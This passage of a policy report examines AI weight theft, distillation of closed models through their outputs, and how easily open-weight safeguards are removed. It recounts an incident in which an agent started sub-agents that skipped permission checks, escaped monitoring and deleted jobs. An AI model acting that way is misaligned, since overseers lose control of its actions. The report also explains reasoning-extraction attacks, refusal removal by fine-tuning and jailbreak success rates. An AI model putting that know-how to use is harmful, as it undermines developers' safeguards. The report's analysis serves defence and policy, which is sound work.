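In its 2024 framework, RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cited the leaks of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and of a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak of its model in January 2024, when press reports put the model's performance close to GPT-4's.

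In 2026 outsiders reached unfinished weights at Fireworks AI, an American start-up that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. The company discovered a break-in on 6 October. Three days later, in its first notice, it confirmed only that intruders had reached internal secrets, such as access keys (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). On 9 November, it said the breach had also affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

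By then Fireworks had suffered a second intrusion. On 24 October, attackers used a compromised cloud supplier to reach its development machines and more customer data. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that investigators blamed the first attack on a well-known criminal group seeking money. Fireworks linked its breaches to a wider crime wave in which hackers hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it. Google's investigators had seen such thefts run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day.

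The thieves were therefore probably more interested in access they could resell than in the models, and a few customers' unfinished models are unlikely to have spread much dangerous capability. But the company did not say that the break-in had affected models until a month after the first notice. A developer that lost frontier weights might take just as long to find out.

Hugging Face, a major host of open-weight models, disclosed another intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent system, which reached internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

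People have also used a restricted frontier model without permission. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, which had unusually strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations. A small group gained access on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group worked out where the model was hosted partly from information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

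Anthropic's August document describes what appears to be the same incident. ai.rud.is reports that contractors at data-labelling companies had access for about two weeks, and that Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody obtained the weights, so this was enough to end the breach.

None of these 2026 incidents involved the finished weights of a leading closed model. This is only weak evidence that no one has stolen such weights, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew about had never become public.

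### Slowing the files down

Weights are large, so a company can make them slow to steal by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of proposed rules for the highest level, recommends enforcing the limit in hardware. A hacker who takes over the software then still can't send data any faster. The time needed to copy a model is:

seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ limit in bits per second

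A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits. The table also shows a 140-gigabyte model, which has about 70 billion weights.

| Outbound limit | 140-gigabyte model | One-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 3.1 hours | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 31 hours | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 13 days | 93 days |

A slow transfer gives the security team more time to notice. Suppose the team has an independent 2% chance each day (an invented figure) of spotting a theft in progress. It would catch a 2.2-hour transfer about 0.2% of the time and a 93-day transfer about 85% (1 − 0.98⁹³).

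The limit can still help even if nobody notices the theft. Open-weight models have recently matched the best closed models' hacking skills after about four to seven months. If a thief starts copying a model on the day it is finished and needs 93 days, they get it only one to four months before an open equivalent appears. To remove that head start, the company would have to limit the copying speed for a one-terabyte model to between 0.4 and 0.8 megabits per second.

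These times are best cases for the defender. A thief who could compress the weights from two bytes each to half a byte would need 23 days instead of 93, with some loss of quality. If ten data centres each held a copy and each had its own limit, a thief with access to all ten could take a tenth of the model from each and finish in just over nine days.

The connection must also carry answers to customers. At about four bytes per token, one megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second, so a service that sent a million tokens a second (another invented figure) would need 32 megabits per second. A thief who used that whole connection could copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days, but would block the customers' answers and reveal the theft.

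Under the proposed SL5 rules, a company could reduce legitimate traffic by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, summarising results, or keeping systems that need a lot of data inside the protected area. It would also monitor for weights hidden in ordinary traffic.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether output limits are practical. Some thought the limits would be an extremely useful defence and barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would not work and would severely harm it. Based on the arithmetic, how practical a limit is seems to depend a lot on where the model runs. A tight limit is less disruptive at a research site that holds an unreleased model than at a data centre that serves millions of people.

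### Insiders, lost productivity and more copies

An output limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a storage device. RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but they disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical.

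The number of people with access matters because small individual risks add up. If each person independently had a hypothetical 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the yearly chance of a leak would be 2% with 20 people and 63% with 1,000. Requiring two people to approve access lowers the risk because a dishonest employee would have to recruit or deceive a colleague.

AI agents that work inside a company can pose similar problems. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, so staff found out only because of the deletions. The company believes it was an accident but has no record to confirm this.

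Researchers bear much of the burden of tighter security. At SL4, a company gives up significantly more convenience and efficiency than at lower levels. At SL5, it may have to leave a fault in a running service unrepaired because the repair would require connecting an outside device to the isolated network. RAND suggests reducing the burden with restricted interfaces that let researchers run experiments on a model but not copy its weights. These interfaces are better suited to work that needs only a model's answers or a few measurements than to work that changes the weights directly.

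Tighter security at the developer also doesn't protect copies held elsewhere. Anthropic expects its own weights to become harder to protect as it adds computers from more suppliers, some with weaker security than others. Fireworks had the same problem when attackers reached its machines through a cloud provider. Each new supplier that holds a copy has to meet the same standard, because a thief could steal the weights from any supplier that doesn't.

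Anthropic also expects thieves to put more effort into stealing weights as other ways of getting a model's abilities are restricted. Stricter identity checks and defences against distillation make it harder to get those abilities through the model's public service, so theft becomes more attractive by comparison. A developer that tightens either defence may therefore have to strengthen its weight security to keep the risk of theft from rising.

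Rivals can also learn how a developer trained its model without taking the weights. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories. RAND notes that some of it can be passed on in a brief conversation or picked up from a glance at a screen, which a limit on outbound data can't prevent. But a rival who learns a method this way still has to pay to train a model with it.

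## Can copying a model through its outputs be stopped?

Developers can make distillation slower and more expensive, but they probably can't stop it while they sell access to their models. A copier needs only the model's answers, which every customer pays for, and doesn't have to get past the company's security as someone stealing the weights would. In 2026 Anthropic alone counted nearly 200 million exchanges that it attributed to copiers. There is good evidence that the copying happens, but much less evidence about how far it improves the copiers' models.

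### How a student model learns from a teacher

In the classic form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a developer trains a "student" model to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" assigns to each possible next token. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the two models give these (invented) probabilities:

| Next word | Teacher (*p*) | Student (*q*) |
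|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 90% | 60% |
| Sydney | 8% | 30% |
| Melbourne | 2% | 10% |

The training software measures the mismatch with a *loss*, a number that falls as the student gets closer to the teacher:

loss = −Σ *p* × ln(*q*)

Here the loss is 0.60. It would reach its minimum, 0.38, if the student's probabilities equalled the teacher's. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the loss over a very large number of such predictions.

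The teacher's probabilities carry more information than the right answer alone. The 8% for Sydney tells the student which mistake is plausible. To make such small preferences count for more, Hinton and colleagues divided the raw score *z* for each word by a "temperature" *T* before turning the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

At a temperature of *T* = 2, the teacher's probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% become 69%, 21% and 10%. The developer applies the same temperature to the student during training.

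This method requires inside access. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers who distil with permission may be able to use the teacher's probabilities or its internal activity. Customers of a closed model generally see only text, which the service produces by drawing each token at random according to the probabilities. An outsider therefore trains the student to give a high probability to each token *y* in the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it:

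loss = −Σₜ ln *q*(*y*ₜ | prompt, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

If the teacher answers "Canberra", the loss is −ln(0.60) = 0.51, and the outsider learns nothing about the probability the teacher gives Sydney. But an outsider who asked 100 times would get about 90 Canberras, 8 Sydneys and 2 Melbournes, and the average loss would again be 0.60. With enough samples, training on text has the same target as training on the probabilities at *T* = 1. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes copying less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

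Copiers can use a stronger model (the teacher) for more than producing outputs for their own model (the student) to imitate. CNAS describes copiers who have the teacher invent training tasks, clean up other data, or grade the student's work. In grading, the student attempts a problem, the teacher judges the attempt, and training rewards whatever the teacher approved. The teacher's judgment can be a single word, even when the attempt is thousands of tokens long.

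### What a thousand examples can do

A 2025 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, showed that a student model may need little text from the model it copies. The researchers gathered 59,000 questions and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning and answers. They picked 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety, and used them to fine-tune an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

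| Examples used for training | Competition maths (30 problems) | General maths test | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 84% | 49% |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 37% | 91% | 52% |
| 1,000 chosen carefully | 50% | 93% | 58% |
| All 59,000 | 53% | 93% | 58% |

The student had already learned a lot of mathematics, so the examples probably taught it mainly to reason at length before answering. A thousand examples might do much less for a skill the student lacked entirely. But the last two rows matter for any defence that limits how much text a copier can collect, because removing 98% of the data lowered the score by one competition problem out of 30.

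### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought it from resellers.

| Company | Exchanges | Share | What it mainly sought |
|---|---|---|---|
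| MiniMax | over 13 million | 79% | Coding and use of software tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 21% | Coding, tool use, data analysis, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses and data attached to the requests, which in DeepSeek's case led to specific researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic's post describes this evidence but doesn't include it, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

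Seven months later the reported numbers were far larger. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) reports that this was about three-quarters of the total across five campaigns. Copiers also reached at least one of Anthropic's strongest models. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the only misuse case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model was one of distillation.

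The same month, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

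On 30 September OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' *reasoning*, the working notes a model writes before it answers. Customers see only a summary of this reasoning. The full notes are useful to a copier because they contain steps that the final answer leaves out. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning in readable form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

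*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when it shut the campaign down, OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users. It did not say how many of the 16,000 attempts succeeded. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but gave no technical evidence, citing security.

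The accused companies' side is largely missing from this coverage. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment but printed no reply. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported the February accusations without a response from any of the three companies. The article also covered sceptical online commentators, who pointed out that Anthropic had itself been accused over how it gathered training data. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. This history is relevant to whether Anthropic's complaint is fair, but it is not evidence about whether the copying took place.

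Most of the accusations therefore come from competitors or a rival government, but some support comes from outside both groups. The Stack's *Stolen valor* covers a paper in which eight researchers at seven institutions showed that people could obtain hidden reasoning from closed models. Their results suggested that Moonshot may have done so, and also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

### How much text the copiers collected

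Whether sixteen million exchanges are a lot depends on their length and on what the copier does with them. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, they total 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the 15 trillion tokens a large model might train on.

But most of those 15 trillion tokens are web pages and other general text, from which a model learns language and facts. Developers then use a much smaller set of worked examples to teach it how to solve problems. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of such examples for its reasoning model R1. Sixteen billion tokens would be two and a half times that amount.

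The exchanges may also have been much longer than 1,000 tokens. CNAS cites Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who estimates that the 16 million exchanges held 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 each. If the average length was the same for every company, the totals were:

| Company | Tokens at 1,000 per exchange | Tokens at Lambert's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 billion | 122–325 billion |
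| Moonshot | 3.4 billion | 32–85 billion |
| DeepSeek | 0.15 billion | 1.4–3.8 billion |

CNAS writes that even a share of the total would exceed R1's set of examples "by orders of magnitude". An equal three-way split would give each company 8 to 21 times the size of R1's set, which is closer to one order of magnitude. But the split was not equal, and DeepSeek's share comes to less than 60% of R1's set even at the top of Lambert's range. The February figures therefore support a much stronger claim about MiniMax than about DeepSeek, for which they are weak evidence.

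Small amounts of data can still matter. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are 150 times as many examples as the s1 researchers used. In some of those exchanges Claude graded answers, and a grade only a few tokens long can influence a lot of training. The companies could also ask for exactly the skills their models lacked.

### Dates that do not fit

The agencies' advisory contains an apparent error that anyone can check. It lists models from which DeepSeek supposedly took data "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the listed models came out later:

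| Listed source model | Released |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and used the V3 name for new versions until December, so the agencies may have meant the later versions. That would explain some of the entries, but not how DeepSeek could have copied GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, before either was released.

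The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a permissive licence. Such a licence generally permits distillation, so this entry doesn't belong in a list of malicious copying without further explanation.

The advisory's errors are a reason to put little weight on its finer details, such as which model supplied which skill, but they don't show that DeepSeek or Moonshot is innocent. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also on DeepSeek's list, and both were available before R1. According to Just Security, OpenAI separately told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

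### How much copying contributes

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from distillation, and assessments by those who have studied it differ. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development. They cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which indicate effort but don't show how much the models improved. Anthropic wrote in February that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

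CNAS is more cautious about measurement, though it considers the evidence strong enough to justify government action. It argues that skilled companies in a competitive market would not run such large campaigns if they gained nothing from them. It also cites Chinese engineers who have hinted that the industry relies on copying. In limited tests by Epoch AI, which CNAS cites too, distillation meaningfully improved models on particular benchmarks. China's industry for producing expert training data is also less developed, which may push companies towards copied data.

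These arguments make it likely that distillation helps, but distillation could be worth the money without being central. A company might buy millions of answers to save a few months of work it could have done anyway.

CNAS explains that to measure directly how much the copied data contributed, researchers would have to train the same model twice, with and without that data. They lack the Chinese companies' starting models, other training data and copied answers, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not isolate the effect of copying either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science tests than on abstract puzzles, but that pattern could come from distillation or from a decision to use scarce computing power on commercially useful skills.

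A perfect defence against this kind of copying could open a large gap between closed and open models, or it could delay the spread of some skills by only a few months.

### Finding and closing the accounts

A single request for help with data analysis looks the same whether it comes from a student or someone copying the model. Developers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as near-identical prompts from hundreds of users, shared payment methods, or new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. Anthropic has also tightened checks on accounts for universities, security researchers and start-ups, which copiers had often used to gain access.

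A weakness of account bans is that new accounts keep replacing the banned ones. Anthropic found one reseller's network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of ordinary customers. Just Security reports that replacements appeared within hours.

Banning accounts quickly can still make copying more expensive. At its peak, the traffic that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* reports that Anthropic now closes some accounts within two hours of an attack. If every account lasted two hours, a copier would need about 42,000 new accounts a day to keep up that volume. OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

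A copier can also spread its requests among several companies so that none of them sees the whole campaign. The agencies want developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare what they see, and both Anthropic and OpenAI share warning signs with other companies. CNAS points out that privacy promises limit this sharing. Amazon, for example, tells its cloud customers that it doesn't share their prompts or a model's answers with the model's developer, so Anthropic may see little of a campaign that reaches Claude through Amazon.

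Resellers hide the customer's identity as well. Since 20 November, OpenAI has required companies to get approval before reselling direct access to its models. This rule only constrains resellers who want to comply with OpenAI's terms.

Account checks cannot undo copying that has already succeeded. Once one company has distilled a closed model and published the copy, others can distil from it without contacting the original developer.

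### Hiding the reasoning

Developers have recently put most of their effort into hiding the model's reasoning. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on the hope that technology could solve the problem. He spoke on 23 July, a day before the campaign against OpenAI's own models surged.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, reports an experiment on how much hidden reasoning is worth. Researchers trained two copies of the same student on an advanced OpenAI model's programming and defensive security work. One copy saw the full reasoning and the other saw only the summaries that customers get. Both then had a short period of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training rewards its correct answers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026)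 gives the scores on two hacking tests:

| Test and conditions | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench, after, with a small reasoning budget | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

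In every row but the third, the students could reason at great length, and the student trained on the full reasoning did better. In the third row, which tested them on ExploitBench with a small reasoning budget, that student did worse.

The teacher model did only permitted, defensive work, yet full records of that work made the student model better at exploiting known flaws in software. Refusing dangerous requests therefore does not stop a copier from acquiring a dangerous capability through harmless ones. Anthropic's own experiment had a similar result. A student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a standard coding test, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries.

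The student model that learned from summaries of the reasoning still did well in both experiments, so hiding the full reasoning reduces what a copier gains but doesn't eliminate it. A copier can also train another model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from the visible answer and summary.

To protect the hidden part, OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their reasoning and checks both requests and answers for leaks. Its newest models also discard their earlier reasoning if someone edits the conversation that produced it. OpenAI had six AI models attack these defences and adapt to the responses:

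| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, new defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The drop from 54.0% to 0.2% is 270-fold, but an attacker would choose whichever method worked best. To collect 1,000 pieces of reasoning, as many as in the s1 study, an attacker would have needed about 1,900 attempts against the old defences (1,000 ÷ 0.54). Against the new ones, the better method, which succeeds 0.9% of the time, would need about 111,000 (1,000 ÷ 0.009), or 60 times as many. This is a large improvement, but an operation that sends millions of requests a day could still manage it unless the company closed the accounts first. These rates are also averages, so one attacker may have done much better than the others.

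According to 新智元, OpenAI aims to reduce how much material copiers can get and to make getting it slower and more expensive. OpenAI's own figures are more consistent with limiting extraction in this way than with stopping it.

### Altering the answers

The agencies also recommend that developers subtly change the answers they give to suspected copiers. The student model then trains on slightly worse text, and the copier may not notice until training is over.

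Altering a model's outputs to hinder copying works poorly where the copier can check the results. A company that collects code can run it and discard whatever fails. The agencies warn that the Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. On maths benchmarks, student models that adapt to altered text recover much more of the teacher model's ability than those that train on it without adapting.

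Deliberately weakening answers to suspected copiers would also do more harm than other defences when the suspicion is wrong. Customers know when a service has blocked them and can complain, but a hospital or security team might act on weakened answers without knowing they were weakened.

### What honest users pay

Toner told the Senate that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against making their products easy to access. Defences against distillation are one example. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's new models discard their later reasoning if a developer's software replaces earlier messages with a summary, trims a tool's results or changes settings partway through a conversation. The model then has to work the problem out again, which costs more, takes longer and can make the answer worse. OpenAI's own tool for shortening conversations avoids this.

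Hiding a model's reasoning to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading also deprives customers of a way to supervise AI agents. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to see when an agent is going wrong. O’Shei writes that the reasoning, though not always reliable, is often the first sign of trouble and can let someone stop an agent before it does damage.

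Anthropic reports that its filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, while OpenAI has published no such figure. Even a rate that low can affect many people, because most requests are legitimate. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attempt to extract reasoning, and the filters catch 95% of those attempts (both figures are invented). Out of a million requests, they would block 950 attempts and, at an error rate of 0.1%, 999 legitimate requests. Just over half of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

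Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so honest customers also pay when the filter blocks them by mistake. Anthropic loses revenue too. 许 reports that the company has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. A developer that does nothing to stop copying keeps that income, so copiers are likely to find some companies with weaker defences.

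### What would show that the defences work

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested by copiers by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure measures the number of reasoning tokens copiers extracted.

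That number can fall for reasons other than success at stopping copying. It leaves out any campaign that Anthropic failed to detect, and according to 日本時事新聞 it covers only the company's own service, so copiers who moved to a cloud provider would not be counted. It also measures how much text copiers collect, not how much ability their models gain from it. In the s1 study, the student model performed almost as well with 98% less data because the researchers could choose the best examples. A copier who lost access to examples at random would lose more ability, as the students trained on random examples did.

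A more convincing test would measure the best student that a determined copier could still train. Anthropic's two students scored 80.4% with full reasoning and 71.8% with summaries, but the same student's score without any of Claude's answers is missing. If that score were 70%, hiding the reasoning would remove 83% of the copier's gain (8.6 of 10.4 points). If it were 50%, hiding the reasoning would remove only 28% (8.6 of 30.4 points).

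Developers could also hire outside teams to run covert copying campaigns on a fixed budget, without telling the staff who look for such campaigns. The teams would report how much data they collected before the company shut them out, then train a student model on it. This test would count copying that the company's own detectors miss, and the teams could adapt their methods as they went.

A slower way to check whether the new defences work is to track the lag between closed and open models, recently about four to seven months in hacking. If distillation keeps that lag short and the defences hold, open models should take noticeably longer to match closed models that had the defences from launch. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out three weeks after Anthropic's October announcement, which is too soon to show whether the defences work, since Moonshot could have gathered its data earlier.

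If the lag stays the same over several releases, either the copiers have found a way around the defences or distillation mattered less than the agencies believe. A longer lag would be harder to interpret, because tighter limits on chips could also cause it. Defences against distillation would be the more likely explanation if open models fell furthest behind in the skills that copiers had sought, and only relative to developers with strong defences.

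## Can a model released openly be kept safe?

No developer has found a way to keep an openly released model safe from someone willing to retrain it. Refusals are easy to remove. The most durable safeguard so far is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but the best evidence for this approach comes from biology and small models. It also fails when a user supplies the missing information.

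### What a developer gives up

Much of a closed model's safety comes from controls outside the model, in the service that customers have to use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes what happens to these controls when anyone can download the weights.

| Safeguard | Closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can see how customers use the model | Nobody has an overall view |
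| Filters on requests and answers | They run on the developer's machines | Users can switch them off |
| Account bans | The developer can refuse a customer | Users need no account |
| Repair or withdrawal | One change reaches everyone | Old copies keep working |
| Trained refusals | Customers can only try to talk their way past them | Users can train them away |

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month.

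A developer can still take down its own download page and offer a safer replacement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists both as ways to slow the spread of a harmful model. Developers can also publish filters alongside the weights. The filters help honest users avoid accidents and may stop an attacker with little skill, but anyone else can run the model without them.

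### Why refusals are easy to remove

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned most of what it knows from general text. This training changes how the model responds to those requests but leaves most of the knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal training.

According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, fine-tuning a model on a small number of harmful examples is enough to weaken its refusals, and an attacker can get the model itself to write those examples. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets sometimes weakens refusals too, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may make it less safe without noticing.

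Researchers have tried to build stronger protections into finished models through methods such as unlearning, which trains a model to lose a dangerous ability instead of merely declining to use it. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that people could reverse such techniques by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. In one case, ten examples unrelated to the dangerous subject were enough, so the knowledge had apparently remained in the model.

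Developers of these defences often report much better results than outside researchers do. Casper and colleagues reviewed the evidence in March 2026 and found that developers commonly reported that their models withstood training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defences, the best held for only several hundred steps, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

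### How GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 responded to dangerous requests

Some open models hardly need retraining before they will help with harmful tasks. In August 2026 the safety nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test.

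The American government's test a month earlier had more mixed results. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, ran the model on its own servers and gave it 30 openly malicious hacking requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting past refusals. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack from a known software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the test, though less often than other Chinese models.

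The two results are compatible if GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to how a request is worded. In that case, someone could get technical help with a crime by leaving out the criminal purpose. Refusing the task itself would prevent this, but it would also block security teams that need the same help for legitimate reasons. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against an attacker after a commercial frontier model had refused, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

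GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, did no better in a test by Anthropic. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but anyone with the weights can try to repeat the test. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards altogether at about $1,200.

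Tests of refusals have become more common. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that rates how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A good score is useful to a business choosing a chatbot, but a government can't learn from it what the same weights could do after retraining. CAISI notes the same limit in its own results, which measure only how easily people can misuse a model through prompts.

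### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. They separately studied how the attacker could remove the model's refusals and teach it abilities it lacked.

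The researchers easily removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability.

To make the model better at biology, they trained it to search the web, answer specialist questions and find deliberate errors in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice puzzles from security competitions and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

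The biology scores rose substantially. On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the experts' approximate baseline of 20%. But most of the improvement across the biology tests came from removing refusals and from web searches. The model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, though the researchers had created training data to address that weakness.

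The main comparison was with o3, OpenAI's closed model. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 on these, and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web access.

Hacking performance barely improved. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and web searches helped in only 4% of attempts. Any gain on the professional puzzles was within the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time or giving up too early on a promising approach.

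An attacker could make up for some of this by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but against a live system, each failure could alert the defenders.

OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to biological risk but would not significantly advance what the best models could do. The comparison with other open models probably overstates the added risk, because the researchers didn't retrain those models for harm. But the study may understate the risk in other ways, because the training sets were small, the hacking set had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the researchers didn't try to restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original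 training data.

OpenAI was testing its own product, but it used its strongest training methods and an outside evaluator. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

The refusals were completely removed, so the result does not show that gpt-oss had strong safeguards. OpenAI could justify the release because the model was not capable enough to be very dangerous without safeguards. That argument gets weaker as open models improve. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from December 2025, eight months after o3.

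### Keeping the knowledge out

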